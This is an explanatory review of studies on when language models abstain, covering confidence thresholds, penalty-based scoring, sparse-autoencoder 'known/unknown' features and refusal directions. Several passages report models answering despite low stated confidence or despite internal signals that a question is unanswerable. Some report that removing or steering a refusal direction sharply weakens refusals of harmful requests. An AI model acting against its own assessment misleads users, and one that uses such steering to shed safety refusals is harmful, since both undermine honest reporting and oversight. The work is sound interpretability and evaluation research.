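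GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Its confidence from the first phase and the threshold in the prompt had effects of about equal size. But it was far more cautious than its instructions. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the fitted rule is

threshold at which it abstains half the time = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percentage points. At 80% confidence, this comes to 46%. A model that followed the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%, while GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at 46%. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a threshold of 10% should never lead to abstention. Yet GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at that threshold, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out. DeepSeek came closest to the instruction, with a half-way point of about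 76% at 80% confidence, although its switch from answering to abstaining was very gradual.

Each 10-point increase in the threshold made the answers GPT-4o still gave only about 1.1 points more accurate. The model responded to both the instruction and its own confidence, but its confidence was an imprecise guide to which answers were wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues also measured verbal confidence. After the first phase, they showed each model the question again with its own answer and had it choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These labels separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for the corrected probabilities. They still improved predictions of abstention in all four models, both when the models chose freely whether to answer and when the prompt set a threshold, though the improvement for DeepSeek under a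 set threshold was tiny.

The researchers conclude that output probabilities and verbal confidence each capture part of a richer internal state, and that abstention depends on both. If they are right, models decide whether to answer partly by using a self-assessment that detects errors only slightly better than chance. That could help explain why GPT-4o abstained on so many questions it would have answered correctly.

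### How much did the set-up encourage abstention?

The fifth option explicitly offered abstention as a choice, and the prompt in the second phase urged the model to take it. The abstention rates are therefore limited evidence about ordinary use, where questions come with no such option or warning. The finding that the model abstained mostly on low-confidence questions is less affected, because a general push towards caution would raise the abstention rate but would not by itself concentrate abstentions on those questions.

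The selection of models and prompts matters more. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of their analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. This was statistically sensible, since so few abstentions leave little to analyze. But a model that almost never abstains, even when the prompt recommends it, is evidence on whether models use confidence to decide whether to answer. The claim that all the models did this covers four of the five they tested.

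The fourth-phase prompt that the researchers used for GPT-4o worked poorly on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only about a third of the time at the highest settings. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Selecting the prompt this way made a strong effect of the threshold almost certain, but it didn't guarantee the effect of confidence that they also found. The paraphrases also show how much the behaviour depends on phrasing. All 20 meant the same as the original prompt, yet 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at the highest threshold.

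The models also had to reply with a single number and no reasoning, so this tested only quick judgments about facts. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether models that reason at length decide in the same way.

### When errors cost points

Wang and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, gave the models no threshold and changed the price of an error. In their test, RiskEval, the prompt says that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If a model has confidence c in its answer, it can expect to score

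c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

c > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. A model that is 80% confident can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. A model that used its confidence this way would therefore abstain much more as the penalty rose.

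Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two models trained to reason at length. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set written by experts; GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, school maths problems. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose to as much as 100, the models' abstention rates stayed almost flat, and they kept answering nearly every question at penalties where they should have declined most of them. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, which is reasonable because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right.

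The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if someone had applied the formula to its stated confidence. The table shows results for four models, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, so at a penalty of 9, a score of −0.5 means a loss of 5 points per question.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: own decisions | Humanity's Last Exam: rule enforced | GPQA Diamond: own decisions | GPQA Diamond: rule enforced |
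|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

Enforcing the rule greatly improved every model's score on these two sets. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the models had useful information about their uncertainty and failed to act on it. But most of the gain at high penalties came from answering less. A model that abstained on everything would score 0, and on Humanity's Last Exam all ten models scored below that even with the rule enforced, because their stated confidence was so inflated that many wrong answers passed a threshold of 90% or more.

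The GPQA Diamond average that also includes low penalties is better evidence that the confidence was useful. By that measure, GPT-5 mini scored 0.252 with its own decisions and 0.320 with the rule, while always abstaining would have scored 0. On the easy maths problems, where nearly every answer was right, the rule made almost no difference.

The main finding doesn't depend on how good the stated confidence was. A model that compares its real confidence with a threshold should abstain more often as the threshold rises from 50% to 99%, unless nearly all its confidence levels lie outside that range. Explicitly instructing models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain changed almost nothing.

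The prompt did encourage answering, however. It called the model "a careful expert test-taker" and told it to provide its "best answer" and then state its confidence. If a model follows that order without reasoning first, it writes the number after it has answered, so the number can't have affected the decision to answer.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Abstaining is one way for a model to act on doubt. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested three others on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

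Pal and colleagues had models bet on real forecasting questions. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, then in a separate prompt showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its own beliefs. A model that considers an event 70% likely should bet on it if the market's probability is 40%. No model followed its earlier estimate in more than 79% of its bets, and some strong models, including the GPT models, often bet against theirs in most cases. Nearly all the models had picked the right side in a practice round with a fair coin, so they could do the basic arithmetic.

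Seeing the market's probability may have changed some of the models' beliefs. But a model that lowers its estimate from 70% partway towards the market's 40% should still bet on the event, though it would expect to gain less. Each model also made mostly the same choices when the researchers changed how it should value its winnings, so the bets were fairly stable even though they did not follow the confidence the models had reported.

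The second experiment is closer to abstention. The models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that they were told was reliable, but only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues checked whether each model searched more often when its confidence was lower, without assuming a particular threshold. They used a rank correlation, where +1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relationship. Most correlations were positive but well below +1. Mistral's was close to 0 when the researchers used its verbal confidence, as was Llama's when they used its output probabilities.

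In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model would back down more readily on answers it had been less sure of. The models were moderately consistent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, and the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

Across these experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent. The average correlation was 0.17, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Verbal confidence had a much lower calibration error than output probabilities, 0.13 against 0.43, but agreed less well with what the models did. Pal and colleagues consider two explanations likely: the measurements miss the confidence that the model acts on, or the model has no single, stable confidence across situations.

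### A threshold the model has to work out

In the two main experiments, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty from which they had to calculate one. Wu, Tam and colleagues tested this calculation separately in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), using models from 2024 and early 2025.

In the most extreme setting Wu and colleagues tested, a right answer scored 0, a wrong answer lost a point, and refusing scored 0, so a model could never do better than refusing. On real science questions with four options, models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had four choices and the same payoffs, models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could weigh the payoffs, but mostly didn't when they also had a question to answer.

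Models scored higher when separate prompts asked for an answer, then for the model's confidence in it, and then for a decision on whether to answer or refuse. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA and from −0.36 to 0.01 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt brought no consistent improvement. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also did better with separate prompts, but both still scored below zero on GPQA, where refusing every question would have earned zero.

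Having to work out the threshold explains part of the conflict, but stating the threshold is not always enough. Moon stated it to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of post-training, and asked them short factual questions without answer options. Moon then varied the threshold and, separately, added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

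At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the instruction required more abstention at the higher threshold.

An abstention rate of 91% left little room for an increase, but the threshold also had little effect on models that abstained far less. Mistral-7B, for example, abstained about 50% of the time at every threshold. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the 12 versions hardly reacted to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did react in that test, but the threshold still shifted their decisions about their own answers by only about 3 points.

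Model size probably matters, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek did respond to a stated confidence threshold in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Moon also cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

### Inviting the model to abstain

The type of question doesn't explain the conflict. Wu and colleagues found that models refused far too rarely on multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues found the same on GPQA Diamond, which is also multiple choice. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models can abstain a great deal on the open questions in PopQA, which include many about obscure facts.

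When the prompt just asked for an answer, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of these questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. GPT-5 mini was also one of the models whose abstention rate barely changed with the penalty in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. They clearly matter, though, because Llama-3-8B declined almost everything when given the same instruction.

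GPT-5 mini also abstained selectively. Zong and colleagues asked it for a best guess after each abstention and found that it had declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. They then tried a prompt that asked for its confidence, gave a few principles about honesty, and stated payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". With this prompt, it declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right.

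These payoffs set a threshold of 70%, because answering is worth c − (1 − c), which exceeds 0.4 when c is above 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, a penalty of about 2.3 gives the same threshold. The two versions pose the same problem to anyone maximizing their expected score, but the first gives credit for abstaining and the second gives none. According to Zong and colleagues, the payoff for abstaining was the strongest influence on what the models did. Moon's results suggest that whether abstaining earns a reward matters more than the size of the reward. In that experiment, the threshold was also the credit for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect.

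### Does stated confidence stand in for the real thing?

The remaining explanation is that Wang and colleagues compared the models' decisions with the wrong signal. They acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than the confidence it states. This is plausible because Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence and output probabilities were only moderately correlated in the models they tested, and that each helped to predict abstention.

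The raw output probabilities were also extremely high. DeepSeek's scores had to be divided by 29.3 before its confidence matched its accuracy. If a model acts on uncorrected confidence close to 100%, it will answer even when the penalty is severe. That decision would be reasonable given its confidence, so the mistake would be in the confidence itself. Moon makes a similar point about models that abstain on nearly everything, whose behaviour would be consistent if they gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

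This could explain some of the flat abstention rates, but not the effect of inviting a model to abstain. Inviting GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" gave it no new information about the facts, but it went from answering nearly every question to answering less than a third. The decision to answer must depend on something besides confidence in the answer, and the wording of the prompt strongly influences it.

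The two main findings are therefore compatible. Kumaran and colleagues mostly studied which questions a model declines once the prompt has made abstention attractive, and found that confidence loosely influences the choice. Wang and colleagues studied whether a model declines more questions when errors are penalized more heavily. Confidence makes little difference there because the model doesn't adjust its threshold. A model can thus pick out its less certain answers fairly well, while the prompt's wording largely determines how many of them it withholds.

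The influence of confidence is hardest to see when a prompt doesn't mention abstention. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions in that condition, and Moon's small models answered 96%. Training and grading that reward guessing may have led models to abstain only when their confidence is very low, or the confidence signal may not reach the part of the network that makes the choice. The steering experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because Gemma's prompts always included the option to abstain (option 5).

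## What turns "I don't know" on and off inside a model?

Chat models decline to answer some questions even when the prompt doesn't mention that option. Researchers have searched the hidden states of several models for the parts that produce these replies, mostly using a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in, so each number takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

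hidden state ≈ constant vector + Σ (activation of feature j × direction of feature j)

Each entry in the list is a feature. Training penalizes the network for inaccurate reconstructions and for using many features at once, so most activations are zero on any one token. Researchers then read texts in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "sports". The labels are interpretations, and the reconstruction is only approximate. But unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Raising a feature's activation adds a multiple of its direction to the hidden state, so every feature can also serve as a steering vector.

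### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate the names a model can recall facts about from those it can't. They had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and later repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

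They gave each feature two scores: how much more often it was active on the last token of known names than of unknown ones, and how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, which favours features that work for all four. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on the real titles *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

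The researchers found these features in the base model, before any post-training. They then tested whether the features affect the chat version, which declines some questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case the model invented a birth date for Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had previously declined to discuss.

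The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction than the experiment that added it, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state. The two experiments come close to meeting the standard of both adding and removing a signal, at least for name recognition in this one small model. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

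The features also affect recall. Some attention heads copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. A model that wrongly treats a name as unknown might therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored and be more likely to decline to answer.

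### A default that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a stand-in for the model's feed-forward networks out of 30 million features and mapped, for each prompt, which features strengthened or weakened which others. Because the map describes the stand-in and might not hold for Claude, they tested its predictions by changing the features' activations in Claude itself.

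Without the chat format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses an invented name, with "Pickleball", a plausible guess. When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, Claude apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Features related to sports still pushed it to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Much of the input to the "can't answer" features came from features that are active on almost any prompt in the chat format, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also helped activate the "can't answer" features, and these name features too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

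Michael Jordan's name, by contrast, activated features specific to him. Those features in turn activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

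The circuit misfired when the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active again, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, Claude declined to name a paper. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name activated none of the "known answer" features.

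This account is based on four names and one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are selected successes. They had to change the features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, although a similar intervention had worked on Gemma with LeBron James. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

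### Recognizing a name is not knowing the fact

If this account is right, it explains one way hallucinations arise. The features that suppress "can't answer" respond to a familiar name, even when the model can't recall the particular fact requested. For example, a model may have been trained on a lot of text about Karpathy's field and career without being able to say which papers he wrote. His name can then suppress a correct "I don't know", and the model makes up a plausible answer. This would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors about famous people more often draw on real associations with them.

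The definition of a known name in the Gemma experiments has the same gap. A name counted as known if the model got two facts about it right, however many others it would have got wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also searched for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, they found a feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model began its answer. In ordinary web text, the same feature is active on passages about things nobody has disclosed or worked out, such as the cause of a fire. But they excluded questions the model declined from the right-or-wrong test, so it included only wrong answers that the feature had failed to prevent.

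Newer models show a similar gap between familiarity and knowledge. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, along with fabricated names. Only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without intervention. Steering it away from familiarity raised its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it towards familiarity lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to 0%.

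Yet when Gemma-4-12B did answer questions about the most-viewed tenth of names on Polish Wikipedia, only about 25% of its answers were correct. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 16%. A probe could distinguish real names from fabricated ones in Qwen's hidden states too, but Qwen answered either way. A model can therefore have a usable familiarity signal without any tendency to decline questions about unfamiliar names.

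Recognition can also fail. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. This suggests that false familiarity persists in recent models, but the models' own statements can't show whether a circuit like Claude's is responsible.

### Is declining always the default?

Qwen's behaviour suggests that the default varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked a much smaller version, Qwen3-1.7B, 784 factual questions. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a recent year. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events and got about two thirds of them wrong. It confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, for example. This model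 seems to attempt an answer by default, and a recent date seems to prompt a refusal more readily than missing knowledge does.

Kazei also steered the model towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly. Most replies then opened like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals; the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its hidden states, worked equally well. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens and has little effect on the knowledge behind it.

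This matters for the experiments on Gemma 2 because Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information". A reply that opened this way and then gave an answer could have counted as a refusal. When Kazei steered the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 87% of the replies that opened with a refusal also ended as one if the steering vector was longer than the hidden state, but only 30% to 40% did with smaller vectors. The very high refusal rates may depend partly on the size of the steering vector.

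*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split between models in tests of which people they recognize. Some models often said they didn't know an obscure person, while others always wrote a confident biography. Post-training is a likely reason for the difference. Claude guessed a sport for Batkin without the chat format and declined to guess with it, while Gemma already had recognition features before post-training. Pretraining may therefore teach a model to recognize names, and post-training may determine whether it declines to answer when a name is unfamiliar.

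### Do different reasons for declining share a mechanism?

A model may also decline because a question is ambiguous or because answering would conflict with human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared these causes with missing knowledge, mainly in Qwen3-4B. For each cause, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether that cause was present. For ambiguity, they asked when "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" came out and then removed the year, since several films have that title. For missing knowledge, they replaced *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel. For values, they paired harmful instructions with harmless ones. They then averaged the difference in hidden states over 64 pairs to get a direction for each cause.

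The researchers measured the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 for missing knowledge and values, and 0.09 for ambiguity and values. The largest of these, 0.19, corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so all three pairs were close to perpendicular.

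Even so, steering for one cause often affected the others. For example, the model had declined to name the editor of the *Canberra Times*, a question in the ambiguous set because the answer depends on the date, but subtracting the missing-knowledge direction made it invent an editor. The directions for missing knowledge and values each affected all three kinds of question, while the ambiguity direction affected missing-knowledge questions but not values questions. Random directions had no clear effect. The test questions were new but constructed in the same way as those used to build the directions, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of prompt.

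Overlap was greater among questions that lack an answer for different reasons. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared questions about passages that lack the needed evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the cosines between the directions for these three types ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. The single direction that best fits all three captured 55% to 67% of their combined squared length. It would capture 33% if the three were perpendicular and 100% if they were identical.

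Adding this shared direction made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions they had previously answered. The abstentions were often unjustified. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that there was no record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra. The direction also increased abstention in open-ended conversation, so it may represent a general tendency to withhold an answer.

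Researchers disagree more about whether refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on values share a direction. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found almost no overlap, while Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a great deal.

| Source | Models | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 on average across layers, 0.18 at most |
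| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B | 0.25–0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Three models with 7–9 billion parameters, with and without extra refusal training | 0.70–0.79 at the layer of closest match |

Llama-3.1-8B appears in two rows with different results, so the choice of prompts or layers must account for some of the disagreement. Son and colleagues matched their prompts closely in topic and wording, and drew them from areas such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse. A request for a fictional person's phone number resembles a request for a real person's, which could make the two directions look more alike. Son and colleagues also excluded borderline cases by keeping only questions that all their models handled as intended.

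Removing a direction separates the causes of refusal more clearly than adding one. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while the rate of admitting ignorance went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal. They found that adding the direction for any category raised refusal rates in much the same way, and that the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its reply. But after they removed the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

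Most plausibly, models detect the various reasons for declining separately, then produce the refusal through a partly shared mechanism. Son and colleagues similarly propose that a common component commits the model to declining and the last layers specify the reason. The overlap has practical consequences, since Lim and colleagues found that steering models away from abstention also weakened their refusals of harmful requests.

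The experiments provide less evidence about ordinary gaps in knowledge. Itai and colleagues used invented names to represent missing knowledge, and Son and colleagues used fictional or otherwise unsupported subjects. A direction built from such questions may mostly track unfamiliarity. If so, it would be of little use when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact, as with Karpathy's papers.

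## Why do models answer questions they register as unanswerable?

Models often answer questions that their hidden states mark as unanswerable, although adding an abstention direction to those states can make them decline. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, a probe can tell the answerable questions in SelfAware from the unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds) of 97.4%. Yet the model abstains on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions on this benchmark are almost unrelated to whether a question has an answer.

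Along the direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the unanswerable questions that Llama answers lie slightly farther on the unanswerable side than the ones it declines, so the failures aren't borderline cases either.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Wagner found that the wording of SelfAware's questions reveals much of the difference between answerable and unanswerable ones. The abstention count relies on labels from a 3-billion-parameter model, with only 15 replies checked by hand. Many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical or subjective, so a reply that presents several views might count as an answer even though it claims nothing false.

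Similar gaps appear in models that reason at length before replying. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out necessary information, although they did well on solvable ones. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, but the trained Qwen3-Thinking still detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases and abstained in only 63.6%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models represent whether a problem is solvable, but their replies don't reflect it.

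### The margin between answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens inside a model when it answers a question it registers as unanswerable. They argue that models produce signals against answering, but these signals come late and are often too weak to reverse an earlier push to answer.

The researchers tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things like unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Questions in MuSiQue require facts from several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of those documents.

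For each question, the researchers looked at the scores for the first token of the reply, just before the model wrote anything. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. They then computed

margin = score of the top answering token − score of the top abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and a negative margin means it is about to abstain. The sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then abstained.

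The final hidden state is a sum of everything the attention heads and feed-forward networks have added, so the margin is a sum too:

contribution of a component = component's output · (vector for the answering token − vector for the abstaining token)

The two vectors are rows of the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores. The margin is the sum of the contributions, a term for the starting vector, and any constants. The calculation treats the model's final rescaling of the hidden state as fixed.

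Here is an invented example. Suppose the starting term is +0.2, an attention head in layer 8 contributes +1.1, the feed-forward networks in layers 12 and 17 contribute +2.4 and +1.6, and the one in layer 26 contributes −3.8. Then

margin = 0.2 + 1.1 + 2.4 + 1.6 − 3.8 = +1.5

The late signal against answering is the largest single term, but the model still answers. With a margin of 1.5, the top answering token is about four and a half times as probable as the top abstaining one. The last term would have to fall below −5.3 for the model to abstain.

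Across the ten models and three benchmarks, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. The margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. It was also negative on about 29% of the answerable questions. Because the AUROC is below 1, no threshold would eliminate both kinds of error.

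The balance between the two errors varied widely, even within one model. Llama 3.1 8B was about to answer 35% of the unanswerable questions in KUQ but only 2% of those in MuSiQue, where it was also about to decline 74% of the answerable ones. A general tendency to answer can't explain that result.

### Which components decide?

To find the components that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each candidate attention head and feed-forward network by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. The components that mattered were those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open or stayed open despite the pressure to close.

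The researchers call the components that passed this test the commit-abstain circuit. It contains 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The researchers tested only 72 to 87 candidates per model, which limited the circuit's size, but quadrupling the number of candidates in three models added at most three components to the circuit. The circuit's summed contributions had the same sign as the full margin for 88.4% of questions.

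The main support for the theory comes from the order of the contributions. The running total rose through the first 80% of the layers both when models wrongly answered and when they correctly abstained. It then fell sharply when they abstained, but kept rising for a while before falling when they answered.

Models probably detect the problem by the middle layers, where probes can read answerability, and only later turn it into a decision. The analysis can miss this early detection because it counts only what each component adds directly to the scores of the two tokens. If an early component detects missing information and a later one turns it into a push towards "Sorry", only the later one shows up in the sum. The analysis also doesn't identify what causes the early push to answer. A familiar name may contribute, as it did in Claude's circuit, and so may a preference for specific wording.

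One of the paper's two worked cases fits the theory well. Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ labels this question unanswerable, but the model answered "Yes". The feed-forward network in layer 19 contributed +8.27, and the negative contributions from later layers, the largest of them −2.73, were too small to offset it.

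The second case doesn't fit as well. A passage about a Scottish election stated that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats, and the question asked whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's had not, with a margin of +1.38. But the 20 largest contributions from the circuit that is supposed to explain the push to answer add up to −5.22, so the rest of the model must have supplied about +6.6. The reply, like the "Yes" about multiple sclerosis, was also arguably a fair correction of a badly framed question. Some of the errors in these benchmarks may be reasonable replies to odd questions.

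### What happens when researchers remove or amplify the circuit?

Nguyen and colleagues divide the circuit into commitment-promoting and abstention-promoting components, but these names are misleading. A component counts as commitment-promoting if its contribution to the margin is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, even if it never pushes towards an answer. For example, a component that contributed 0 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, even though it would be an excellent detector of unanswerable questions. The paper gives the converse example of a component that contributes about +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones, which counts as abstention-promoting even though it pushes towards answering in both cases.

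This helps to explain a result the researchers call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components changed 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. If these components mainly pushed the model towards answering, removing them should have made it abstain more often. Removing them also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components outside the circuit. These components therefore carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, and the model's decision depends on that information.

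In eight of the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components changed about as many decisions from abstaining to answering (9.2% on average) as from answering to abstaining (9.5%). Across all ten, the figures were 17.1% and 7.8%. That difference appears to fit the theory's prediction, but two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, account for more than half of the 17.1%.

The researchers also amplified each group. The table shows the average effect of moderate amplification, up to three times normal strength.

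| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each amplification reduced one error and increased the other by about as much. It changed how inclined the models were to answer, but didn't make them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

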